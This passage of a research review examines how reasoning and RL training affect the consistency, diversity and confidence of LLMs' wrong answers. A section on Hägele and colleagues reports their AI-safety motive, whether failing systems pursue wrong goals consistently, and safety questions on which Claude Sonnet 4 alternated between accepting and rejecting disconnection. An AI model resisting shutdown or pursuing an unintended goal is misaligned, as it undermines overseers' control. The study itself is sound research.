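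If thinking had no effect, all ten comparisons would show a rise by chance about once in a thousand tries. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the comparisons come from just two models answering the same problems. Individually, six of the ten differences on all problems have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but only three of the nine on shared problems do, all on multiple-choice questions (Althoubi counts four, but only three of the published intervals exclude zero). For open-ended mathematics, the evidence is that the difference is in the same direction in five small samples of 12 to 28 problems each.

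The design rules out model size, training data and tokenizer as explanations for the difference, since they are identical in both modes. Althoubi argues that models' tendency to favour options in certain positions can't explain it either, because that tendency comes from the weights and the prompt, which didn't change. However, the comparison is only partly between reasoning and no reasoning, because the models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem with thinking off, presumably with much of the working in the answer itself. With thinking on, they wrote about 6,300.

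The other four models broadly fit the pattern. Two of them, Olmo-3-Think 7B and 32B, are reasoning models, and the other two, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, are not. Althoubi predicted in advance that reasoning models would score above 0.45 on MATH-500 and non-reasoning models below it, counting Qwen3's two modes as separate models. All eight models matched the prediction. On each multiple-choice benchmark, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of the 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. In every exception, a Gemma model scored above an Olmo model.

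### Fewer slips or a stronger pull

Thinking might raise the collision index by drawing more samples to the same wrong answer, or by removing the scattered mistakes and leaving the repeated one unchanged. These two causes have very different consequences.

Suppose a model answers the architect question eight times without thinking. One answer is correct, three are 38 because of the false birth year, and four are careless slips that all differ. Six of the 42 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, so $C = 0.14$. With thinking, the model corrects the four slips, leaving the three 38s as the only wrong answers, so $C = 1$. $C$ rises even though the false birth year still produces three wrong answers and the majority vote changes from wrong to right.

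Restricting the comparison to shared problems doesn't separate these cases, because both can occur within a single problem. Telling them apart requires the share of *all* samples that give the most common wrong answer, which Althoubi doesn't report. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) raises a similar objection to training studies that track entropy, a measure of how widely a model's probabilities are spread. Falling entropy can mean that the model has dropped errors or that it has lost useful ways of reaching the right answer.

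Althoubi also reports that models gave 43% to 65% as many distinct answers on the open-ended benchmarks with thinking as without it. This is weaker evidence than the index, since a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer distinct answers anyway. On AIME, the published rates imply that the 8B model gave about 537 wrong answers without thinking and 144 with it. Its distinct answers fell by less, from 292 to 143.

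Repeated wrong answers in open-ended mathematics seem to reflect repeated reasoning errors. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a judge model to compare pairs of wrong solutions to 127 maths problems. Pairs with the same final answer shared the same mistake more often than pairs with different answers.

### Why majority votes don't get worse overall

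If wrong answers agree with each other more, majority voting should help less. At first sight, results on MATH-500 confirm this. Voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points in the four reasoning models and 3.5 points in the four non-reasoning models.

But the reasoning models had much less left to gain. The 8B Qwen3 model with thinking was already right 94.8% of the time and rose to 96.4%, which is 1.6 of the 5.2 points available. Without thinking, it rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, or 5.0 of 15.6 points. Althoubi therefore calculated the share of the available gain that voting captured,

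$$\frac{\text{acc}_8 - \text{acc}_1}{1 - \text{acc}_1},$$

where $\text{acc}_8$ is the accuracy of the vote and $\text{acc}_1$ that of a single sample. The average was 25.0% for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others. Within the Qwen3 pairs, it was 31% with thinking and 32% without at 8B, and 29% and 30% at 32B. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models captured more, 16% against 9%.

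Voting remains effective because thinking reduces the number of problems on which the pattern of errors matters. Althoubi uses "danger zone" for the problems on which fewer than half the samples are correct. Averaged over the ten comparisons, it covered 36.9% of problems without thinking and 13.6% with thinking. For the 8B model, it shrank from 80% to 17% of problems on AIME, but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA-Diamond.

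Votes may well have become less reliable inside the danger zone, where one to three of the eight samples were correct. There, the vote picked the correct answer 9.8% of the time in the reasoning models and 14.4% in the others. The reasoning model was also less accurate in both Qwen3 pairs, at 6.7% against 13.0% for the 8B model and 14.9% against 20.1% for the 32B model. However, each reasoning model had only 47 to 107 such problems, and Althoubi treats the result as supporting evidence.

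*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from extra samples level off early on modern models, and attributes this mainly to their solving most problems on the first try. Self-consistency's shrinking benefit therefore needn't come from models repeating the same wrong answer. However, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most hard science problems for two small models.

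Concentrated errors are more clearly a problem for anyone who uses agreement to judge whether an answer is right. Althoubi measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For the 8B model on MATH-500, AUROC was 0.952 without thinking and 0.918 with it. On the other benchmarks it was 0.869 without thinking and 0.805 with it, and the 32B model showed a similar drop. Agreement was still informative with thinking on, but slightly less so. The drop appears in the pooled figures but in only three of the five individual benchmarks.

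### Weighting votes by confidence

One obvious repair is to give confident samples more say. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a vote that adds up a confidence score $c_i$ for each sample $i$ with answer $a_i$ and returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\, c_i.$$

If five samples give 38 and three give the correct answer, 65, a confidence-weighted vote selects 65 only if its samples have, on average, more than 1.67 times the confidence of the others. If no sample gives the correct answer, no weighting can recover it.

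Althoubi tested seven ways of setting the weights. Six used a single signal: a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal state), the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, the probability of the answer, the length of the response, agreement between samples, or the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

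The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With so few disagreements, the individual tests could not have detected a small benefit from weighting, but the data do rule out a large one, at least with eight samples.

Turning thinking on also reversed the sign of one signal's weight. The *log-probability* of an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer's words, so a high value looks like confidence. In the six-signal combination fitted to the 8B model, its weight was +0.129 without thinking and −0.176 with it, so with thinking on, a more probable answer counted as evidence of an error. Althoubi suggests that the chain has already committed the model to an answer by then, so the probability measures how firm the commitment is. The reversal is less solid than the collision results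 because it concerns one weight, without error bars, in a combination with five other signals, including agreement. At 32B the weight was negative in both modes.

Response length separated right from wrong answers well on MATH-500 (AUROC 0.838 to 0.929), with no difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. But it was less accurate for every model on the other benchmarks Althoubi tested. Counting hedging words worked mainly because longer responses contain more of them. For the 8B model with thinking, the hedging count's AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.807 to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

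Two other papers report that using the model's confidence improves on a plain vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) filters the samples by how confident the model was at each stretch of its reasoning. With 512 samples per question from gpt-oss-120b, filtering raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from the plain vote's 97.0% to 99.9%, a gain of a little under one question on average out of 30. Althoubi tested only weighting, with far fewer samples, and says the result does not cover filtering. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a reasoning model to state its confidence and used the stated values to weight votes on TriviaQA. With 16 samples, the weighted vote scored 79.05% and the plain vote 78.59%.

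The results are compatible. Confidence can improve a vote slightly when the signal is good or there are many samples, but in these experiments it helped little on questions where the model firmly prefers a wrong answer.

### Reinforcement learning and the loss of diversity

Althoubi's experiment can't show what training contributed, because Qwen3's weights are the same in both modes. Other studies examine reinforcement learning itself, and most find that it makes a model's answers less varied.

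The best-controlled experiment is by Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. Yang trained five versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with reinforcement learning and one with supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions. Each version answered each of 1,000 maths problems 256 times. The original model gave an average of 18.2 distinct answers per problem, compared with 4.0 to 4.4 after reinforcement learning and 8.6 after fine-tuning. The most common answer's share of samples rose from 51% to between 83% and 85% with reinforcement learning, and to 69% with fine-tuning.

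These figures include correct answers, and the trained models were correct much more often, which explains part of the narrowing. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise found that both kinds of training reduced the variety of answers to 60 AIME questions, and that reinforcement learning reduced it much more.

Training narrows a model's answers to problems it can solve because the reward favours the correct one, but the narrowing on unsolved problems needs another explanation. Under DeepSeek-R1's training rule, a question whose sampled responses are all wrong produces no update. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, argue that the easier questions then determine how the weights change, which can make correct answers to the hard ones even rarer. In two small models, they found that the spread of responses fell after training at every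 level of difficulty. After training, the 1.5B model never solved 17% of the test problems it had previously solved one to four times in 256 attempts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also reports that diversity lost on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones.

Yang tested two reasoning models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, along with the starting model from which both were trained by further reinforcement learning. Each model answered 1,060 competition problems 128 times. Training had opposite effects on two of the AIME problems. The starting model solved each of them in 14 of 128 samples, while ProRL solved one in 105 samples and never solved the other.

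Each further-trained model failed every attempt at 33 problems (3.1%) that the starting model had solved at least once. On these problems, one wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. In half the cases, it was already the starting model's most common wrong answer. Yang's explanation is that training amplifies answers that are already common. The correct answer can therefore become dominant if the starting model's errors are scattered, but a tempting wrong answer may do so if the errors cluster on it.

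Chance accounts for some of the 33 problems. Even if a model hasn't changed, a problem it solves once in 128 tries on average will go unsolved in the next 128 tries more than a third of the time. But the effect is real for at least some of the problems. In an earlier run with a shorter token limit, ProRL failed on 22 such problems, and 13 of them stayed unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

Yang also gave ProRL the start of a correct solution to problems it had kept failing. It never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and did so in 17% of attempts when given 4,096, nearly the whole solution. In one problem, checking led ProRL back to its error, which is a behaviour people worry about in reasoning models. It worked out the step needed for the correct answer, 179/250, then expressed doubt about it and went back to the simpler but wrong 89/125, which it gave in 125 of 128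 samples.

Such cases are a small minority. Yang found that reinforcement learning improved results on hard problems on average. Two larger models, with 7 billion parameters each, had fewer locked problems (1.3% and 2.1%) and no demonstrable overall loss. The drawback appears only with a great many samples. The four versions Yang trained were far more accurate than the original on a single try, but with several hundred attempts per problem, they solved slightly fewer problems at least once.

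### Narrower paths, better recovery

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, looked at reasoning steps instead of final answers. They collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 AIME questions and merged steps that meant the same thing to build a tree of alternative routes for each question. They compared models trained on examples from a stronger reasoning model with the same models after further reinforcement learning. They drew 128 continuations per model from 200 shared points in the trees and counted how many differed in substance.

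Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct continuations by 2.3 for Qwen3-8B and by 8.0 for Gemma 3 12B. The models came to prefer particular mathematical approaches as well as particular wordings.

An experiment with mazes shows that this loss can occur even when performance improves. The Qwen3-8B model trained only on examples solved 7.6% of the mazes, and the version with reinforcement learning solved 13.0%. When Saha and colleagues blocked every illegal move, so that neither model could run into a wall, the first model's score rose to 62.6% and the second's to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid walls but also made it try fewer of the open routes.

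The same training made the models better at correcting themselves. At dead ends in the mazes, Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. When Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step into a partly finished maths solution, the versions trained with reinforcement learning reached the correct answer more often, by 4 to 29 percentage points across four models. These results suggest that a narrower model isn't necessarily stuck with its first mistake. But a wrong step from another problem may be easier to detect than a mistake the model itself tends to make, and Yang's rescue experiment suggests that a model's own mistakes can be very persistent.

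Saha and colleagues built their trees only from solutions that reached the correct answer, so the study doesn't measure how wrong answers are distributed. Both versions of each model also wrote long chains of thought. The findings make it plausible that reinforcement learning contributes to Althoubi's result, since a model that uses fewer solution routes should reach fewer different wrong answers. A direct test would compute the collision index on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning.

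The training method also seems to matter. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares methods of training a model on its own reasoning and counts cases of "false consensus", in which at least 75% of 16 samples agree on a wrong answer. Among problems with a wrong majority answer, the rate of false consensus varied with the method. The relationship between agreement and accuracy varied too. As agreement increased, accuracy rose from 60% to 89% under the paper's own method but fell from 53% to 43% under a common alternative.

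Training can also reinforce wrong answers when the majority vote serves as the reward, as in test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without known answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the MATH-500 problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended up getting wrong. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the last third of training it almost never did, and the model rarely returned to the correct answer on such problems.

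### Larger models and factual questions

Althoubi's evidence comes from eight samples per problem, drawn from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics or with fixed answer options. For larger models, the closest evidence is from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five samples per question from eight reasoning models. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of 1,037 questions. Ku concludes that the strongest models err deterministically, typically choosing the same wrong option all five times.

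Ku's figures don't fully support that conclusion. GPT-5's first sample was wrong on about 28 questions, and the majority vote corrected 18 of them. For DeepSeek-R1, the vote corrected 9 of about 30. Many of these errors were therefore occasional. High unanimity mostly reflects high accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right will nearly always give the same answer. The ten or so questions that GPT-5 still got wrong after the vote may well be the repeated errors Ku has in mind.

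Long chains of thought don't guarantee agreement. Two small models in the same study had learned to write them from DeepSeek-R1's output, but gave unanimous answers to only 35% and 45% of the questions. Ku also switched thinking off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 but didn't draw repeated samples in that mode, so the study can't show whether thinking made their wrong answers more alike.

When a model repeats a wrong answer, the cause appears to be a stable tendency to give that answer to that particular question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked five open models each question in four separate runs of 32 samples. They used three of the runs to estimate which wrong answers the model tends to give, then predicted the agreement in the fourth. The prediction accounted for nearly all the agreement in runs where the most common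 answer was wrong, so sampling the same model again will tend to reproduce the error. In older GPT-4.1 data, the method accounted for only 59% to 78% of the agreement on AIME, but those data were collected differently, which may explain the gap.

For factual questions like the architect's age, the evidence is thinner. In the TriviaQA experiment in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a single sample was right 74.7% of the time, and a plain vote over 16 samples raised this to 78.6%. On 12.8% of the questions, none of the 16 samples was right, so about half of the model's errors came from questions it never answered correctly. These figures don't show whether it gave one false answer to each of those questions or many. Finding out would require recognising the same false answer in different wordings, a difficulty Althoubi avoided by using numbers and option letters.

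## Whether errors vary more as reasoning gets longer

Althoubi found that turning thinking on made a model's wrong answers match more often. Hägele and colleagues instead compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that were already thinking. They found that a larger share of the error came from answers that changed from sample to sample when the reasoning was longer. This is the main evidence against the idea that reasoning makes a model repeat its mistakes.

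### Splitting error into bias and variance

The split is a standard tool in statistics, where it usually shows how a model's predictions would change with retraining on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and sample it many times on the same question.

For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let $y$ be the list for the correct answer, $f$ the list for one sample and $\bar f$ the average over all samples. The squared error then splits into two parts:

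$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far single samples stray from the average. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total, added up over all questions $i$:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

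The share of error due to variation between samples is 0 if the model gives the same answer to a question every time, so that any error is repeated. It approaches 1 if the average answer is nearly correct and the errors come from samples that differ from it.

Suppose model A answers a question ten times, giving the right answer six times and the same wrong answer four times. Its average puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on the wrong one, so the squared bias is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. The variance is 0.48, the total error is 0.80 and the error-incoherence is 0.60. More than half of A's error counts as variance, even though its wrong answers are identical, because the model switches between the right answer and the wrong one.

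For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a different split, in which the error is the negative logarithm of the probability a sample gives to the correct answer. With their settings, model A would score almost 1 under that split. They report similar trends under both splits, but the absolute values can't be compared.

The abstract on the ICLR conference website calls the measure "incoherence" (Hägele and colleagues). Critics objected that the word suggests muddled thinking, which the researchers did not measure, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The measure does not reflect how often a model errs, so it can be near 1 for a model that is almost always right and is 0 for one that always gives the same wrong answer.

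### What the researchers tested

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all with thinking on. The multiple-choice questions came from the science benchmark GPQA and from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Hägele and colleagues drew 30 samples per question, three for each of ten prompts with different worked examples, so some of the variance comes from changing the prompt rather than from random sampling. They also let the Anthropic and OpenAI models give a probability for every option, so that a model could express uncertainty instead of picking an option at random.

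For longer tasks they used SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix real problems in software projects and automatic tests check the result. They ran 500 tasks 30 times each, recorded which tests each attempt passed, and applied the same split to those results. They measured length by the number of actions the model took.

The last group of questions concerned safety, for example how the model would feel about being disconnected, and the target was the answer a safe system should give. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and rejecting disconnection on almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues also let the models reply freely, without answer options. Free text has no single correct version to measure bias against, so for these replies they measured only how much the meaning varied.

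### Longer reasoning across questions and within one question

The researchers first sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose with length on every task. On GPQA, squared bias also rose, but variance rose faster. The questions that took the most reasoning therefore had more consistent error in absolute terms, but it made up a smaller share of their total error.

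This comparison does not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, since models reason longer on questions they find hard and get fewer of them right. Errors in the answer key may add to the trend. If the key is wrong on an easy question, a model that gives the true answer 30 times is marked wrong 30 times. Models make few other errors on easy questions, so these repeated ones can make up a large share of the total. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no mistakes.

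Splitting each question's samples at the median length controls for difficulty, because both halves then contain the same questions. Accuracy was about the same in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The result was similar on SWE-bench when attempts were split by number of actions.

The median split rules out differences between questions as the cause of the variation, but it doesn't show that length is the cause. A chain may run long because the model is already having difficulty. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) supports this for DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, which solve the same problem with a short, efficient chain on one attempt and a long, laborious one on the next. In Qwen3, length looks more like a fixed tendency, but error-incoherence was still higher in the longer half, so difficulty during reasoning may not fully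 explain the effect.

Critics have proposed another explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. If so, anyone who wrote more, whether a person or a model, would reach a wider range of answers. The median split can't rule this out, because it compares different arguments about the same question.

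### Thinking budgets and averaging

Changing the thinking budget is a better test of whether longer reasoning causes errors to vary more, because it makes the model reason longer in general instead of selecting samples that happened to run long. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The change was small compared with the gap between the shorter and longer halves of the samples.

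Larger reasoning budgets mostly didn't raise error-incoherence, so an unusually long chain looks more like a symptom of an unstable answer than the cause of one. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help the model go back and correct itself. To check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its chain. This rate had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher rate went with more error-incoherence, so neither result supports their explanation.

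Averaging several samples has a more predictable effect. If the samples are independent, averaging $E$ of them divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias alone:

$$\text{error}_E = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by drawing 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaging them in groups of up to 32. For model A, averaging ten samples would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.048 and the total error from 0.80 to 0.37. The remaining errors would be more consistent, with error-incoherence falling from 0.60 to 0.13, because most of the remaining error is bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

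### Larger models and badly chosen training goals

Results are mixed on whether larger models make steadier mistakes. As the Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

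In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Each model then continued from its own previous output, so an error at one step carried over into the next. Error-incoherence rose with every step for most of the run. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. It is unclear how far this applies to a model with billions of parameters that answers science questions.

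The motive behind the study was a question about AI safety: whether a powerful system that fails will pursue the wrong goal consistently or just behave erratically. Hägele and colleagues conclude in a summary of their work that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They make an exception for goals that developers did train for but chose badly. In the paper they divide bias into two parts:

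$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the gap between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. As models become more capable, the first part should shrink along with the variance, but the second would remain and eventually make up most of the error. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because the correct option is also the intended one.

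Errors on factual questions may be more systematic. A reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" pushes every sample toward a guess, however capable the model is. By extension, if the training texts repeat a false birth year for the architect, a better model will learn the false year more reliably. A study of benchmarks whose answer keys match the training goal would show little of either kind of error.

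### Forcing a model to continue

Hägele and colleagues tested budgets that developers provide as settings. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a cruder method, adding "Wait" each time a model was about to stop reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues did with some of their models. They tested three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on mathematics problems.

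Accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. On GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, the smallest model got 82.2% right when it stopped by itself after an average of 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% with about 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% with about 16,000.

The researchers also measured the entropy of the smallest model's answers, which is zero when all answers are identical and rises as they become more varied. On GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 with longer thinking. If they used natural logarithms, 2.79 is about the entropy of 16 equally likely answers. On the harder MATH-500 problems, a little extra thinking raised entropy from 0.02 to 0.12 and accuracy by 1.5 points from 83.2%. With much more thinking, entropy rose to 3.0 and accuracy fell to 78.3%.

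Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gains are an illusion, which more variance is enough to produce. They treat answers as points on a line. The model's answers scatter around one point, and the reward is highest at another, a distance $d$ away. If $s^2$ is the variance of the answers plus the squared width of the reward's peak, the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

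If a model's answers are centred away from the target, increasing their spread at first puts more of them near it. The average reward is greatest when the spread $s$ equals the distance $d$ from the centre of the answers to the target. Beyond that, more spread puts fewer answers near the target.

This shows that variance could produce a rise and a fall, but it describes mathematics problems poorly. An answer near the correct number gets no credit, and random variation rarely produces the exact value. It is at least as plausible that accuracy rose at first because the extra thinking corrected some mistakes. The later decline is easier to attribute to variance, since accuracy fell while the entropy rose steeply.

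Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy by sampling several final answers after a fixed chain of thought. Low entropy means that a finished chain nearly always leads to one answer, but ten separate chains could each have an entropy near zero and still lead to ten different answers. The increase in entropy therefore shows that a model forced to continue becomes less consistent in the answers it gives after the same chain, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers vary when the model starts again.

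On GSM-8K, a majority vote over several separate chains with a combined 16,000 tokens raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10 points over normal thinking. Using the same number of tokens on a single chain, extended by repeating "Wait", lowered it by about 12 points.

### How bias can shrink while variance grows

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe a mathematical model that helps explain why the share of variance might rise with length. They treat reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If $e_k$ is the distance from the correct answer after step $k$, then

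$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ describes how well the step is aimed at the truth, $\gamma_k$ is the weight the model gives it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. A well-aimed step removes part of the old error and adds some new noise.

Take a starting error of 1, perfect aim ($\alpha=1$), a weight of 0.5 and noise with a variance of 0.4. These values are invented.

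| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 89% |

Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, rises from 0% to 89% while the total error falls by 85%. Rising error-incoherence can therefore mean that reasoning is working, because reasoning removes the consistent part of the error first.

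Jin and colleagues prove that the total error eventually rises again, which would give every problem a best reasoning length. With constant values like those in the table, the error only levels off. It would rise again only if something else changed, such as later steps being aimed less well. If steps point away from the truth, $\alpha$ is negative and the bias grows with each step. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and the same weight, the squared bias increases by 56% per step. The architect's false birth year doesn't fit this scheme because the chain converges on a fixed wrong value, so careful steps would remove the variance but leave the bias.

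### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Some tasks seem to produce this growing bias. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. They varied reasoning length by asking for a larger or smaller budget, and by drawing five responses to each question and ranking them by length.

One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest when the prompt contained five distractions. The reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

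In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. This looks like bias, since the predictions for 500 students shifted in the same direction. Providing a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected the shift.

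The models failed differently on logic puzzles. In their shortest responses they worked through the clues in order, while in their longest they tried one arrangement after another and questioned deductions they had already made. Gema and colleagues describe this as high variance in how the models approach the same puzzle. As reasoning got longer, accuracy fell more consistently when the models chose their own length than when the researchers set a budget. A later study by Hägele and colleagues likewise found that natural variation in length had a larger effect than a set budget.

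Gema and colleagues did not calculate bias and variance, so the division into two kinds of failure comes from reading the models' reasoning chains and examining correlations. They also designed the tasks to provoke failures, and longer reasoning did not hurt performance on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports a similar pattern on existing benchmarks, with and without images. Models often reached the correct answer, kept reasoning and then abandoned it, usually because their logic drifted or they reinterpreted an image. Shorter chains did not make this less common, which is further reason to doubt that length alone is the cause.

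### How wrong answers can match more while errors vary more

The studies that seem to disagree compare different things. Althoubi switched thinking on and off, Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter chains while thinking was on, and Ghosal and colleagues pushed models past the point where they would have stopped. Thinking of the usual length could make a model's answers vary less, while an unusually long chain could still make them vary more. Althoubi makes this point about Ghosal and colleagues, and adds that their entropies at the normal stopping point were very low. Those entropies are weaker support than they seem, because they describe the answers that follow a single chain.

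The measures also differ in that the collision index covers only wrong answers, while error-incoherence includes switches between right and wrong. Model A can be compared with a model B that answers the same four-option question correctly once in ten tries and spreads its nine wrong answers evenly over the other three options.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 4 identical | 3, 3 and 3 |
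| Collision index | 1 | 0.25 |
| Squared bias | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A has the higher value on both measures. Its wrong answers always match, but variance makes up a larger share of its error because it is often right. If thinking turned B into A, Althoubi would correctly report more concentrated errors, and Hägele and colleagues more incoherent ones.

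A formula shows when the measures move together. Let $p$ be the share of right answers to one question and $h$ the probability that two wrong answers match, which is the collision index when the number of samples is large. With the squared-error split,

$$\text{error-incoherence} = 1 - \frac{(1-p)(1+h)}{2}.$$

For A, $p = 0.6$ and $h = 1$, which gives 0.60. For B, $p = 0.1$ and $h = 1/3$, which gives 0.40. B's collision index is slightly lower than $h$ because the index never pairs a sample with itself. Error-incoherence rises with accuracy and falls when more of the wrong answers match. Turning on thinking usually improves accuracy, so it can raise both measures.

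At equal accuracy on a single question, error-incoherence and the collision index must move in opposite directions. This makes the median split the hardest result to reconcile with concentrated errors, since accuracy was about the same in both halves. But that accuracy was averaged over many questions, so error-incoherence could have risen even if the wrong answers to each question stayed concentrated. Suppose that in the shorter samples, a model always gets one question right and always gives the same wrong answer to another, so error-incoherence is 0. In the longer samples, it gets each question right half the time and gives one particular wrong answer otherwise. Accuracy is still 50%, and the collision index is still 1 because the wrong answers to each question always match. But error-incoherence has risen to 0.5 because the model now switches between right and wrong on both questions.

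Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed options or tasks with automatic tests, and models may behave differently when they answer factual questions from memory. In the chains that Zhao and colleagues examined, longer reasoning kept returning to the same false answer, but they looked at repetition within a chain, not across samples. The question is easier to settle for GPQA and MMLU, because anyone could use the data that Hägele and colleagues released to calculate the collision index separately for the shorter and longer samples.

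## Whether reasoning makes wrong answers more confident

A model can have two kinds of confidence in a wrong answer. *Stated confidence* is the certainty it expresses in words or numbers, such as "I'm 90% sure". *Answer probability* is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, which a program can read if the developer exposes it. The two can differ widely. When asked an architect's age, for example, a model might give the tokens "38" a probability of 99% and then write that it is only 60% sure. Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models overconfident partly because they measure different kinds of confidence.

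### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, define it in essentially this form:

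$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a stated confidence of 95% and 40 with a stated confidence of 65%. It gets 45 of the 60 right (75%) and 26 of the 40 right (65%). Confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points in the 95% bin and equals it in the 65% bin, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$, or 12 points.

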